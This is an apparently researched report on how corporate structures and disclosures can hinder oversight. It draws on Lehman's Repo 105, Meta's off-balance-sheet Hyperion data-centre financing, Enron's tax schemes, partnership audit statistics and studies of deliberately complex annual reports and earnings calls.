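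Lehman had internal limits on how much the total could rise at the end of a reporting period, but it exceeded them. One guideline set the limit at 120% of the daily average. A former financial controller said that such rules were there to ensure a legitimate business purpose, but it is hard to see how limiting the size of the spike would do that. Keeping to the limits would have made the pattern less conspicuous, which is roughly what Heyes means by investing in uninspectability.

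Lehman didn't disclose Repo 105 to investors in its public filings, and it stated in the notes that it treated repos as borrowing. Kelly said even a careful reader of the filings would not have discovered the practice. Government regulators and Lehman's board were also unaware of it.

Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, knew about the accounting policy and about an allegation that Lehman had used it to move $50 billion. The firm told Valukas that its job was to check whether the accounting was correct, and that Lehman's reasons for the transactions did not matter. It had reviewed the policy "on a theoretical level" and did not think it had to look at the volume or timing of the transactions. Lehman's audit committee had asked Ernst & Young to investigate a whistleblower's allegations about the balance sheet, but the firm never told the committee about Repo 105.

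Valukas found enough evidence for a court to consider claims against senior officers and the auditor over misleading accounts. He did not decide whether the auditor had misread its duties or whether the transactions met the letter of the accounting standard. If the transactions did meet it, the case is more troubling for overseers, because an auditor can check each entry against the rule and still approve accounts that give a false picture.

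More information would not necessarily have helped. When Lehman reported its emergency cash reserve, it also included assets that it had pledged to other banks. On September 10, 2008 it announced a reserve of about $41 billion, and two days later it had less than $2 billion that it could readily turn into cash. The SEC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, both knew that Lehman was including pledged assets and disagreed with this internally, but neither made Lehman correct the figure.

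### Meta's Hyperion data centre

Technology companies now use SPVs to pay for the data centres that train and run AI. One of the largest is Hyperion, a campus in Louisiana that Meta is building for about $27 billion. Meta (2025) announced in October that a joint venture would own the campus. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital hold 80% of the venture, and Meta holds 20%. The funds raised part of their money by selling bonds privately to PIMCO and other investors.

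Meta will rent the whole campus, initially for four years, with options to extend to 20. When a lease begins, a company generally has to record as debt the rent it has committed to pay, so a four-year lease produces a much smaller debt than a 20-year one. The short lease would also worry the bondholders, because Meta could leave long before the rent had covered the cost of the building. To reassure them, Meta gave a residual value guarantee, a promise to compensate the venture if Meta leaves and the campus is then worth less than a set threshold. For example, if the threshold were $20 billion and the campus were worth $12 billion, Meta would pay $8 billion.

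This promise "made all the difference" in starting a bidding war among lenders for the debt, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025). Standard & Poor's rated the bonds A+, one step below Meta itself, and the venture borrowed at a rate only slightly above Meta's, according to *AI债务风险比想象更高！科技巨头3000亿美元“表外担保”暗藏在脚注里* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

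Meta does disclose what it could lose. In its quarterly accounts for March 2026, Meta (2026) puts its maximum exposure at $45.99 billion:

| Part of Meta's exposure to Hyperion | Amount ($ billion) | On Meta's balance sheet? |
|---|---|---|
| Its investment in the venture | 2.37 | Yes |
| Rent for the first four years | 12.31 | No, because the leases begin in 2029 |
| Maximum threshold of the guarantee | about 28 | No, because Meta considers a payment improbable |
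| Money it still has to put in | about 3.3 | No |

The balance sheet therefore shows only about 5% of the maximum exposure, and investors have to read the fifth note to the accounts to find the full amount. The loss would reach that maximum only if the campus became worthless, so the likely loss is smaller, but the note doesn't give enough information to estimate it. The note omits the schedule by which the threshold falls over time and doesn't list the "certain other conditions" on which payment depends.

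The guarantee is also most likely to cost Meta money when demand for computing power is weak. Meta would have most reason to leave if it needed less than it had expected, and its competitors might well need less too, which would make the campus hard to let or sell. Enron's Raptors had a similar flaw, though Meta's guarantee is backed by a highly profitable company.

### Does Meta control the campus?

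Longport's *"Implicit Guarantee" but "Not Consolidated"!* sets out the test that accountants now apply instead of the 3% test Enron used. A company must consolidate a vehicle of this kind if it has the power to direct the activities that most affect the vehicle's economic performance and stands to absorb significant losses or receive significant benefits. Meta's guarantee makes it hard to deny the exposure to losses, so whether Meta must consolidate the vehicle depends on whether it has the power to direct those activities.

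Meta reasons that the most important activity is finding new tenants or buyers for the campus, and that it does not direct this. Critics doubt that Meta lacks control. It manages the construction and the property and will be the only tenant, so nobody else needs to be found while it stays. Meta's reasoning is strongest when applied to the venture's whole life, because the value after Meta leaves could matter more than the rent from the first four years, but Meta still decides when to leave.

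Ernst & Young, which had also been Lehman's auditor, accepted the treatment but singled it out in its report on Meta's 2025 accounts as a matter that required difficult judgement. US auditors routinely have to identify such matters in their reports, so Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* (2026) overstates the case when it calls this a rare warning. The auditor's report does confirm that a competent reader could not settle the question by looking up the rule.

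Meta has since repeated the design. In July 2026, it announced a $14 billion campus in El Paso, Texas, with funds managed by BlackRock holding 80% (Meta, 2026). The guarantee has an initial threshold of about $13 billion, slightly more than the $12.5 billion of debt, so the lenders bear little of the risk that the campus will lose value in its early years, unless Meta can't pay.

### How much of this is debt?

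In March 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, published *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, an analysis of such deals that gives its authors' own views. It calls the deals "shadow borrowing", meaning obligations that are economically similar to debt but mostly sit outside the company's balance sheet. As with Hyperion, the company typically takes a minority stake in the vehicle, signs a long-term lease or commits to buy computing capacity, and sometimes provides a guarantee. The paper warns that trouble could spread if a vehicle couldn't refinance its debt or if lenders called on many guarantees at once, because private credit funds and insurers hold much of the debt and banks provide the vehicles with credit lines.

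The technology companies also borrow openly, and issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025. But *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), another BIS publication, notes that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements are financing a rising share of AI investment. According to the 金融界 article, US technology companies gave up to $300 billion of guarantees in a single year. In one of them, the chipmaker Broadcom provided about $29 billion of support to an SPV that buys AI chips and rents them to Anthropic. A guarantee on chips is riskier than one on buildings if the chips become obsolete sooner.

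Much larger totals have appeared in the press, but they should be treated with caution. *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt* (Stanciuc, July 2026) reports a calculation by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei for Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Stanciuc compares the practice to Enron's but accepts that it is all legal.

*No, Big Tech Isn't Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt* (Leung, 2026), a post by a company that sells financial data tools, breaks the total into $821.4 billion of leases that haven't begun and $829.2 billion of commitments to buy or build things. Leung found both amounts in the companies' public filings, along with about $430 billion of ordinary debt on their balance sheets. A commitment to buy servers next year differs from a loan because the company hasn't received the servers yet.

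Leung is right that these sums aren't hidden and mostly aren't debt, but the companies can't easily get out of them. In March 2026, Meta alone had $182.88 billion of leases that hadn't yet begun and $237.67 billion of commitments it couldn't cancel, compared with $58.75 billion of bonds. Nikkei's two categories leave out residual value guarantees, the part that most resembles the promises Enron and the banks made to their SPVs.

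Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that the Federal Reserve counted $3 trillion of AI commitments that seven companies do not record as debt. The companies' leases, contracts and guarantees have grown faster than their borrowing. The Fed could evidently add up the figures from what the companies had disclosed, but it had to look beyond their balance sheets.

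### The SEC staff letter

After the 2008 crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act made the sponsors of asset-backed securities keep some of the risk, so that they would lose money too if the assets were bad. On July 23, 2026, the law firm Latham & Watkins asked the SEC's staff whether this requirement applies to securities backed by data centres. Six days later the staff agreed that it does not (Stan 2026, *Data centre securitisation*).

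The answer depends on the definition of an asset-backed security, which covers financial assets that turn into cash within a limited time. A mortgage does this because it ends when the borrower repays it. Latham argued that a data centre doesn't, because the owner still has the building after repaying the investors, and it may have gained value. Stan finds the reasoning coherent. It suits land and buildings better than equipment that wears out, but the collateral listed in the letter also includes power and cooling systems.

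The letter has no legal force, but lawyers expect it to let sponsors keep a smaller stake. The lawyers sought it openly, describing the deals to the regulator and getting a public answer to their question. Yet a data centre's sponsor can know more about its prospects than investors do, just as a mortgage sponsor can know more about the borrowers. The definition depends on whether the asset outlives the debt, which has little to do with this difference in knowledge.

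### Flexibility or concealment?

The companies have a good case that these deals do more than move debt off the balance sheet. Meta says the Hyperion venture gives it speed and flexibility, and Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash at the start. The funds also share the construction costs and own 80% of the campus. If Meta leaves and the campus has kept its value, Meta owes nothing under the guarantee. If Meta had borrowed the $27 billion and built the campus alone, it would have carried all the risk of owning a campus it no longer needed. The main terms were public from the day of the announcement.

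It is hard to show that Meta chose the structure to avoid scrutiny, partly because no internal document comparable to Lehman's emails has come to light. The structure costs Meta more than a bond would, since the venture pays slightly more for its debt than Meta would and Meta gives up most of any rise in the campus's value. But in exchange Meta gets the right to leave after four years, whereas Lehman got nothing for the extra cost of Repo 105 except a better-looking balance sheet. The guarantee reduces that benefit because it could make leaving very expensive. How much Meta is paying for flexibility therefore depends on guarantee terms that it has not published.

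Meta seems to have valued keeping the debt off its balance sheet, since it accepted a large contingent obligation and a difficult accounting judgement to do so. This doesn't show that it wanted the deal to be hard to understand. Comparing companies would help, as it did with the bank conduits. If the companies closest to a rating downgrade relied most on guaranteed vehicles, a wish to make their debts look smaller would explain the vehicles better than a wish for flexibility. A change in the accounting rules would provide stronger evidence. If Meta had to record the guarantee as a debt and kept signing four-year leases, it probably valued the flexibility itself.

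## Why are corporate structures and tax schemes so hard to audit?

Enron's tax department built structures as elaborate as the vehicles that kept debt out of the company's accounts. After Enron went bankrupt, it let congressional staff read its confidential tax returns and publish what they found. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Report of Investigation of Enron Corporation and Related Entities* (2003) describes a group with about 3,500 subsidiaries and affiliates. From 1995 to 2001, Enron carried out 12 large tax deals that it expected would save about $2.0 billion in federal tax. It agreed to pay banks, law firms and accountants $87.6 million for their work on the deals, or about 4% of the expected savings.

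Most of the tax savings were years away, but Enron recorded many of them as profit early. By the end of 2001, the deals had saved $257 million in tax and added $651 million to reported profit. Enron had little tax left to save because it paid no federal income tax for 1996 to 1999. Its tax department had annual revenue targets, as if it were one of the company's businesses.

### How a building could yield a billion dollars of deductions

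Project Teresa, which Bankers Trust sold to Enron in 1997, aimed to add more than $1 billion to the tax basis of Enron's head office. The tax basis of an asset is the amount that counts as its cost for tax purposes. An owner can deduct a building's basis from taxable income over many years, which is called depreciation, but can't do this with shares. Cook (2003), in *Written Testimony of Philip C. Cook*, explains the plan on behalf of the examiner whom the bankruptcy court appointed:

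1. Enron put the building, which it already owned, into a partnership in which the bank also invested.
2. The partnership leased the building back to Enron. It also leased corporate jets to Enron and bought shares in Enron affiliates.
3. Some years later, the partnership would hand the building back.
4. Enron would then claim that the building's basis had risen by more than $1 billion, and start deducting the increase.

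The increase depends on a tax rule. When a partner leaves and receives an asset for its stake, the asset generally takes on the basis of the stake. Suppose a company's stake has a basis of 100, and the partnership owns a building with a basis of 10 and shares with a basis of 90. If the company leaves with only the building, the building's basis rises from 10 to 100, and the company can deduct an extra 90 over time. In effect, it has moved 90 of basis from the shares to a depreciable asset. Five of Enron's 12 deals moved basis to depreciable assets, and another four aimed to deduct the same loss twice.

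Teresa initially raised Enron's tax bill, by about $131 million between 1997 and 2001, because it took several entities out of the group's joint tax return. But Enron immediately began recording the expected benefit of the later deductions, which added $229 million to its reported profit by September 2001. An IRS examiner looking only at the tax paid in those years would have seen a company paying more than it had to.

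Accounting rules let Enron record the benefit only if the tax treatment would probably survive a challenge. For deals like this, Enron relied on a law firm's opinion that the treatment "should" succeed, which tax advisers generally take to mean a 70% to 90% chance. The bankruptcy examiner doubted the opinions and concluded that Teresa had no business purpose apart from its tax and accounting results, and that the accounting broke the rules. Enron collapsed before it could take most of the deductions it had planned.

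The law firms had reasons to go along with Enron. Some worked for Enron on one deal and for the bank promoting the next, and Enron paid some firms as much as $1 million for a single deal. Many of their legal opinions depended on whether the deal had a real business purpose. Enron told its lawyers what the purpose was, and they didn't look any further, according to testimony by the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation (2003).

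### What the IRS could follow

The IRS had been auditing Enron regularly since 1989. For the years 1988 to 1994, it raised the company's taxable income by $361 million, but Enron had earlier losses to set against the increase and paid only $4.3 million more tax. Without those losses, it would have owed about $126 million more at a 35% tax rate. Auditing a company with large losses can therefore bring in little tax even when the auditor finds a lot wrong. The Joint Committee on Taxation warned that if the IRS neglects such companies, they can develop schemes that profitable companies then copy.

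Enron also benefited from how long audits take. In February 2003, more than a year after the bankruptcy, the IRS was still examining the returns for 1996 to 2001, which covered all but one of the 12 deals.

To understand a single deal, a reviewer had to piece its terms together from a series of contracts, guess what the parties planned to do years later, and only then apply the technical rules. Companies can also claim attorney-client privilege, which often keeps the most informative documents from the IRS.

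The congressional staff had Enron's cooperation and still needed a year, 46 interviews and more than 140 boxes of documents. Their report and its appendices fill about 2,700 pages. Enron's managers often couldn't find the records they were asked for or answer the staff's questions.

The staff wrote that Enron had the incentive and the ability to complicate its deals "in order to preclude meaningful review", but this doesn't prove that it did so for that reason. One internal presentation, titled "Show Me the Money!", is good evidence that Enron wanted the profits, and most parts of the Teresa deal seem to have helped produce them. Enron needed the partnership to move the basis, the bank to act as an outside investor, and the leases to give the partnership some business. The tax code was also partly to blame. Senator Max Baucus told the hearing on the report that he laughed when he read one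 provision because it was so complex.

### Why companies have thousands of subsidiaries

The number of companies in a group is even weaker evidence of intent. Enron had about 1,300 foreign entities, including 441 in the Cayman Islands, which has never had a corporate income tax. Only about 250 of the 1,300 belonged to active businesses. In the Senate Finance Committee's hearing record, *Enron* (2003), Lindy Paull, chief of staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, gave a mundane explanation. Enron set up a group of companies for each foreign power plant it bid on, most bids failed, and it never dissolved the companies.

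These shells were largely irrelevant to Enron's taxes. They could still add to an auditor's work, because someone has to confirm that a shell is empty before ignoring it.

Large banks can have thousands of subsidiaries. In 2012, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York counted more than 3,000 at JPMorgan Chase. Banks have ordinary reasons for this. A bank may need a separately licensed company in each country where it operates, and it often keeps the companies that came with a merger. It may also put each property, fund or leased aircraft in its own company so that someone who sues over one can't claim the others. A thousand companies that each own one building may be easier to understand than 20 that lend to one another and guarantee one another's debts. An overseer therefore learns more by examining how subsidiaries deal with one another than by counting them.

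### Complexity as a by-product

Teresa's complexity may have come mainly from the effort to satisfy the tax rules. McBarnet (2010), in *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?*, argues that much of the complexity in finance arises this way. McBarnet, who studies how businesses respond to law, had interviewed lawyers, bankers, accountants and regulators over about 25 years. The paper quotes interviews from 2004 to 2007, before the financial crisis gave people a reason to change their accounts.

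The interviewees described law as an obstacle. One banking lawyer explained that traders first ask customers what they need, then consult pricing models, and then ask what the legal hurdles are. The lawyers' job is to find a way past them that they can defend as legal. This is creative compliance, and McBarnet calls the work "legal engineering".

Getting around a rule tends to create a new legal, tax or accounting problem. Lawyers solve it by adding another step, partner, entity or jurisdiction, which may create a further problem. One lawyer called the resulting transactions "hellishly structured".

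Bank capital is a good example. If a bank raises 100 by selling shares, regulators count the money as the highest-quality capital, but the bank can't deduct the dividends from its taxable income. If it borrows the 100 at 6%, it can deduct the interest, which saves 1.8 a year at a 30% tax rate, but an ordinary loan doesn't count as capital. Banks therefore designed hybrid securities that tax authorities would treat as debt and bank regulators as equity.

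An early capital instrument, issued by a bank in 1989, shows how features accumulate as each one deals with a different obstacle. The bank issued preference shares, which pay a set dividend, and made them legally permanent so that it could claim them as top-quality capital. Investors wanted their money back eventually, so the bank gave itself a way to redeem the shares after five years. It issued them through a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), which avoided the need for its own shareholders' approval. A regulator had to understand how these features fitted together to judge whether the capital was really permanent.

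A tax advantage could also make a product easier to sell. One interviewee described insurance policies that existed mainly so that a bank could securitise them. To find enough buyers, the sellers marketed the policies to rich people as a cheap way to avoid inheritance tax. Anyone examining that transaction would have needed to understand insurance, securitisation and inheritance tax.

### Does that count as deliberate?

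The people McBarnet interviewed were deliberately getting round rules, but that doesn't mean they also wanted the complexity to hinder scrutiny. One way to tell is to ask whether they would have accepted a simpler structure with the same legal result.

The interviews contain evidence that lawyers would have used simpler structures if they could. One interviewee said that a product's potential depended on the cost of getting round legal, regulatory, tax and accounting difficulties. On that view, each extra entity adds to the cost, so lawyers will leave out any they don't need.

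On the other hand, McBarnet found that these lawyers worried most about the authorities challenging a structure, and less about financial risk. The authorities are presumably less likely to challenge a structure they struggle to follow, so a lawyer who could simplify it has a reason not to. McBarnet goes further and calls complexity and opacity integral parts of a conscious strategy. The interviews are good evidence that the avoidance of rules was deliberate, but weaker evidence that the complexity was.

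Banks' response to a rule change supports the same conclusion. In January 2003, after Enron's collapse, US accounting rules began to require whoever held most of the "variable interests" in a vehicle to consolidate it. Less than two months later, an international bank's researchers published an analysis of ways to avoid this. Their "holy grail" was a measure of these interests that was defensible but didn't closely match the real risks. For example, a bank that bore 80% of a vehicle's risk but held only 40% of its interests on the chosen measure could leave the vehicle out of its accounts. The researchers were looking for a way to keep the old result under the new rule, which is strong evidence of creative compliance. But they discussed it openly, so it is weak evidence of a wish to confuse anyone.

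A complex structure is just as hard for an overseer to understand whether the firm wants to confuse regulators or only wants the legal result. The firm's motive matters mainly for predicting what it will do next. A firm that wants only the legal result will drop the complexity once it can get that result more simply, while a firm that values the confusion will keep it.

### Partnerships owned by partnerships

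Partnerships make it easy to build structures with many layers. A US partnership generally pays no income tax but passes its profits and losses to its partners, who report them on their own returns. As Equitable Growth's *Tax avoidance among large, complex partnerships in the United States* (2025) explains, a partnership can have any number of owners, including corporations, trusts and other partnerships, and can divide tax benefits among them flexibly.

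Cooper, McClelland and colleagues (2016), in *Business in the United States*, tried to trace partnership income to its final owners. Most of the researchers worked at the US Treasury and had access to tax records for 2011. They linked 3.6 million partnership returns to 25 million forms showing each partner's share, then wrote a program to follow the income through each layer of ownership.

Researchers could not classify the partners who received 20% of partnership income, often because they found no tax return that matched the partner's tax number. Another 15% of income, partly overlapping with the first group, was in circular structures. If partnership A owns part of B and B owns part of A, income from A can pass through B and return to A, so the researchers couldn't link it to a single source. The two problems together affected 30% of partnership income, or about $200 billion.

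Untraced income may still be taxed. Cooper and colleagues suspected that most of the unclassified partners' income went to corporations. They estimated an average tax rate of 10.6% on the untraced income, compared with 15.9% on partnership income as a whole. Because they had to assume a rate for partners they couldn't identify, the gap isn't evidence of evasion. The overall rate was low partly because 45% of partnership income was capital gains and dividends, which the law taxes lightly, and partly because tax-exempt and foreign owners received about 15% of it.

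Outside the tax system, overseers may have no record of who owns a company. Most US states let people form a company without naming whoever ultimately owns or controls it. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was meant to fill this gap by requiring most small companies to report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Reporting began in January 2024, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report their owners, except American ones.

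The change preserved opacity, because investigators can't look up names that nobody has filed. But it probably had little effect on large corporate groups. The law had always exempted large operating companies and most of their wholly owned subsidiaries, so it would have revealed little about a group like Enron.

### What audits of partnerships find

Layers of ownership can multiply an auditor's work. Suppose a partnership has ten partners, each of which is a partnership with ten partners, and each of those has ten owners. If the IRS finds an extra $1 million of income at the top, an equal split gives each of the 1,000 owners at the bottom $1,000 of it. The IRS used to have to correct every owner's return, and some large partnerships have hundreds of thousands of partners. GAO's *Large Partnerships* (2014) warned that the growing number and complexity of these businesses were hindering audits.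 Under a 2015 law, the IRS can generally collect from the partnership itself for tax years from 2018, though the partnership can choose to pass the correction on to its partners.

The results of past audits are hard to interpret. Audits of large partnerships left the return unchanged twice as often as audits of large corporations did, according to Accounting Today's *IRS plans better audits of large partnerships*. When the IRS did change a partnership's return, the average adjustment was negative. These figures make auditing large partnerships look like a waste of money.

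*The Spiderweb of Partnership Tax Structures* (Hess, Black and colleagues, 2024) maps the ownership of millions of partnerships. It found that 80% of partnership groups were a single partnership owned directly by individuals, while the most complex groups resembled webs. Audits of complex partnerships were 4% less likely than audits of simpler ones to lead the IRS to assess extra tax, but the amounts were larger when they did. Each $1 spent on auditing complex partnerships produced $20 of assessments, more than eight times the figure for corporations.

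Both results could be right. GAO, as reported by Accounting Today, defines large partnerships by assets and number of partners, while Hess and colleagues define complex ones by ownership structure. A few very large assessments can also produce a high average return even if most audits find nothing. And an assessment is only what the IRS says a taxpayer owes, which the taxpayer can dispute.

An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2025), where one of the researchers works, calls these webs "intentionally complex". Larger assessments don't prove intent, because complex partnerships may have more income, and investors who join one another's projects can create a web without planning to.

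Many audits may also change nothing because the IRS picked the wrong partnerships. GAO found that the IRS chose which partnerships to audit using statistical models built on unrepresentative samples and untested assumptions, and had no plan to improve the models using audit results. The IRS also hadn't defined "large" or "complex" precisely enough to guide its enforcement. Auditing randomly chosen partnerships, with enough time to finish, would help to show how far poor selection, correct returns and lack of time each explain the audits that change nothing.

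A newer IRS programme was supposed to choose better which partnerships to audit. The IRS used AI to screen 282,884 partnership returns for 2021, had specialists review 150 of the largest, and selected 82 for audit. TIGTA reports that by the end of 2025 the IRS had closed 36 of these cases, 33 of them without changing the return. That is a poor start, but 43 audits were still under way, and audits that find problems probably take longer to close.

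Partnerships could also escape the screening without any complexity. The IRS ran the model only once, so it never considered 2,204 qualifying returns that arrived after February 2023. A partnership whose tax year ended at an unusual time could file on schedule and still be missed. The IRS has agreed to run the model several times a year.

### Enforcement in 2026

Audits of partnerships have become rare. TIGTA gives IRS figures for those with at least $10 million in assets, a lower threshold than GAO uses:

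| | 2011 returns | 2023 returns |
|---|---|---|
| Returns filed | 140,577 | 334,686 |
| Share audited | 2.7% | less than 0.1% |
| Implied number of audits | about 3,800 | fewer than 335 |

The number of audits therefore fell by more than 90%, so the growth in partnerships explains only part of the drop in the rate. The 2023 figure could rise a little because the IRS still has time to examine some of those returns.

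The IRS had planned to raise the audit rate to 1% for 2026 returns, using money Congress granted in 2022. That grant included $45.6 billion for enforcement, but by February 2026 Congress had taken back $41.8 billion of it. The unit that audits partnerships and similar businesses had 1,079 employees in January 2025 and lost more than a fifth of them by the end of the year. IRS managers said they would have to reconsider how many large partnerships they could audit.

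The cuts affected much more than partnership audits. The IRS lost about 36% of its examination and collection staff between the 2024 fiscal year and January 2026, and audit revenue fell from $10.0 billion to $6.5 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35 percent in FY 2025*.

Audits of the largest corporations held up much better. The IRS closed more of them in 2025 than in either of the two previous years, according to Morgan Lewis' *Corporate audits remain high impact despite lower audit counts* (2026). They produced an average of $30.6 million in recommended extra tax, up from $13.6 million in 2020 but down from $89.6 million in 2023. Evidently, the IRS can still examine very complicated taxpayers when it gives them priority.

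If audits of complex partnerships return $20 for every $1 spent, the IRS does oddly few of them. One possible reason is that $20 is an average for cases the IRS had picked as promising, and the next case might return much less. But even at a quarter of that rate, each $1 cut from these audits would cost the government $5 in assessments.

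## Do companies write disclosures that are hard to understand on purpose?

Tax examiners can demand a company's contracts, but investors mostly have to rely on what the company publishes, and companies have a lot of freedom in how they write it. Enron, for example, mentioned its dealings with Fastow's partnerships in its accounts without making clear what the dealings were for. Researchers have scored tens of thousands of annual reports for readability to find out whether ordinary companies do something similar.

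### Measuring how hard a report is to read

The usual measure is the Fog index, which Robert Gunning developed to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs to understand a text at the first attempt:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables).

"We lost money this year because our biggest customer went broke" has 11 words. One of them, "customer", has three syllables, so 9% of the words are long and the score is 0.4 × (11 + 9) = 8. A company could instead write, "Profitability deteriorated during the period as a consequence of the insolvency of a counterparty representing a significant proportion of consolidated revenue." That sentence has 21 words, 11 of them long, and scores 29.

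Li (2006), in *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*, used the Fog index to score 55,719 annual reports that US companies filed with the SEC between 1994 and 2004. A score of 12 to 14 is supposedly ideal, and 18 or more means that a text is unreadable. The average report scored 19.4, which is unreadable by that standard, while editorials in the Wall Street Journal averaged 15.2.

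*Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* (Loughran and McDonald, 2014) argues that the index works badly on business writing. Most of the long words in annual reports are common ones such as "company", "operations" and "management", which don't confuse investors. The index can also give a low score to text that is hard to understand. For example, "The put is struck at par and knocks in at sixty" describes the crash insurance in a product like Fixeo, the French investment with the 8% headline rate. Few savers could explain that sentence, but it scores only 4.4 because it has just 11 words, all of them short.

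Loughran and McDonald recommend using the size of the computer file instead. They found that companies that filed larger reports afterwards had more volatile share prices, earnings that differed more from forecasts, and more disagreement among analysts. File size is easy to measure, but padding and useful detail both increase it. Loughran and McDonald believe that more complicated businesses don't fully explain their results. Their later paper, *Measuring Firm Complexity* (2023), proposes a way to measure how complicated a business is.

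### Less profitable companies write longer reports

The published version of Li's study (2008) confirmed that companies with lower earnings file longer reports with higher Fog scores. The difference in Fog scores is tiny. In the 2006 draft, a company a quarter of the way up the earnings ranking scored only about 0.05 points more than one three-quarters of the way up, while the middle half of all reports ranged from 18.4 to 20.2. Li also calls the difference in length small, but the figures imply that companies with losses wrote reports about 20% longer than profitable ones, after controlling for size, age and other characteristics.

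A stronger result is that, among profitable companies, those with harder-to-read reports kept less of their profit in later years. If a company with a score of 18.4 can expect to repeat 80% of this year's profit, Li's estimates imply that a similar company with a score of 20.2 can expect to repeat only 75%. This suggests that managers may write less clearly when they know that a good year was a fluke.

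The link between hard-to-read reports and short-lived profits was stronger at companies with more unexercised stock options, which give their holders a reason to keep the share price up. But Li found no sign that companies with losses wrote less clearly when those losses were likely to last, even though their managers would also have had something to hide. Readability also didn't predict share returns over the next four years, so investors either weren't fooled or were fooled too little for the test to detect. Li calls it a puzzle how managers benefit.

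Li also looked for language that psychologists associate with lying. Liars tend to refer to themselves less and use fewer words such as "but" and "except". Companies with low earnings did both more often, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The test is weak because psychologists developed it for individuals telling personal stories, while managers and lawyers write annual reports together.

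### Does bad news take longer to explain?

A company's report can be long and hard to understand even if its managers want everyone to understand it, because some events take more explaining than others. A company that sold more of its usual product can say so in a sentence, but one that lost a factory in a fire has to explain the insurance claim and perhaps a loan whose terms it has now broken.

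Li acknowledges this problem, and Bloomfield (2008), in *Discussion of "Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence"*, weighs several explanations for the results. Most of the link between earnings and Fog comes from the section in which managers discuss the year's performance. They have more freedom there than in the notes to the accounts, but they also have to explain there what went wrong. Siano and Wysocki raise a different objection, having found that readability scores depend heavily on how many numbers a text contains, and that this accounts for most of the links earlier researchers found between readability and economic outcomes.

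Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, tried to separate obfuscation from information by studying earnings calls, in which managers present quarterly results and then answer financial analysts' questions. The analysts discuss the same complicated business but have little reason to obscure it, so their language can show how complicated the discussion needs to be.

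Suppose a company's managers answer analysts' questions with a Fog score of 17, while managers of similar companies usually score 14 on equally complicated questions. The method counts 14 points as information and the other 3 as obfuscation.

Bushee and colleagues applied the method to 60,172 calls between 2002 and 2011, according to a summary by Arnold (2018). They measured how far each company's share price moved for a given amount of trading. The price tends to move more when investors suspect that others know something they don't, because fewer of them are willing to trade. Complex language overall was associated with larger price movements, as earlier researchers had found. But the part that Bushee and colleagues classed as information was associated with smaller movements, and only the part they classed as obfuscation with larger ones. For the median company, obfuscation was associated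 with a fall of as much as 12% in liquidity, meaning how easily investors can trade without moving the price. The calls of companies that were doing badly contained both information and obfuscation.

The method can still misclassify clumsiness as obfuscation. A manager who rambles under pressure will score higher than the analysts without trying to hide anything. The method may also miss some deliberate obfuscation, because a convoluted presentation could prompt convoluted questions and so raise the benchmark.

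Even so, the distinction between informative complexity and obfuscation seems to be real. *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity during Conference Calls?* found that informative complexity predicted faster earnings growth and obfuscation predicted slower growth. Analysts adjusted their forecasts correctly for both, while investors reacted correctly during the call only to obfuscation. Barth, Mansouri and Woebbeking (2025) also studied earnings calls and found that precise technical language helps experts exchange information. Plainer language might therefore help the public but slow down specialists.

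### Very good news can be complicated too

The companies with the best news don't write the simplest reports, which suggests that hiding bad news isn't the only reason managers complicate them. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* sorts earnings announcements from 1994 to 2019 into ten groups by how the share price moved at the time. The companies whose shares rose most and those whose shares fell most wrote more complex reports than the companies in between. The differences were again small, with average Fog scores for all ten groups between about 19.5 and 19.7.

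The paper's model offers an explanation. In it, a manager who has to report on a new technology can choose between a brief summary that anyone can follow, a technical account that tells experts more, and technical padding that tells nobody much. Experts recognise padding, but other investors notice only that the report is complicated.

In the model, a manager with excellent news wants the share price to react as much as possible, so they give the full technical account. A manager with terrible news wants the price to react as little as possible, so they pad the report. A simple report is safer for a manager whose news is only fairly bad, because experts would recognise padding and assume that the news was terrible. In one version of the model, share prices rise on average after complex reports and fall after simple ones. An overseer who investigated the most complex reports would then pick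 many of the companies with the best news.

In the model, padding a report works best when few investors are experts. It works only because some managers can't choose how they report, so a complicated report may have an innocent explanation. If every manager could choose, investors could assume the worst about any complicated report, and managers would gain nothing by padding.

### An experiment with true but complicated reports

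Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, tested whether people do assume the worst. Their 294 participants, all aged 25 or under, played 30 rounds of a game in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each round, the computer paired them at random, one as sender and the other as receiver. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and chose how many numbers the report would contain, up to 20. A report with one number stated the secret number. For a longer report, the computer picked numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number, so a five-number report of a 3 might read 7, −4, 9, −10, 1.

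The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number and earned more for a closer guess. The sender earned more for a higher guess. Both knew how the other earned money.

Because senders couldn't lie, the reasoning that ought to expose hidden fees applies here too. Every sender with a number of 2 or higher should report it in a simple form to avoid being mistaken for someone with a lower number, so receivers who see a complicated report should guess 1.

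Only senders with the highest numbers followed this logic. More than 72% of those with a 9 or 10 used five numbers or fewer. Most of those with a 1 or 2 used the maximum of 20. Senders with middling numbers used 15 or more about a third of the time, which in theory they should never do.

It worked, because receivers guessed too high when the secret number was low. The average guess was 1.2 too high for a 1, but only 0.4 too low for a 10. The computer guessed at random for the few receivers who ran out of time, which caused some of this error, but receivers made larger mistakes with low numbers even without those cases. The median guess was correct for every secret number, so senders profited from the receivers who got the sum wrong.

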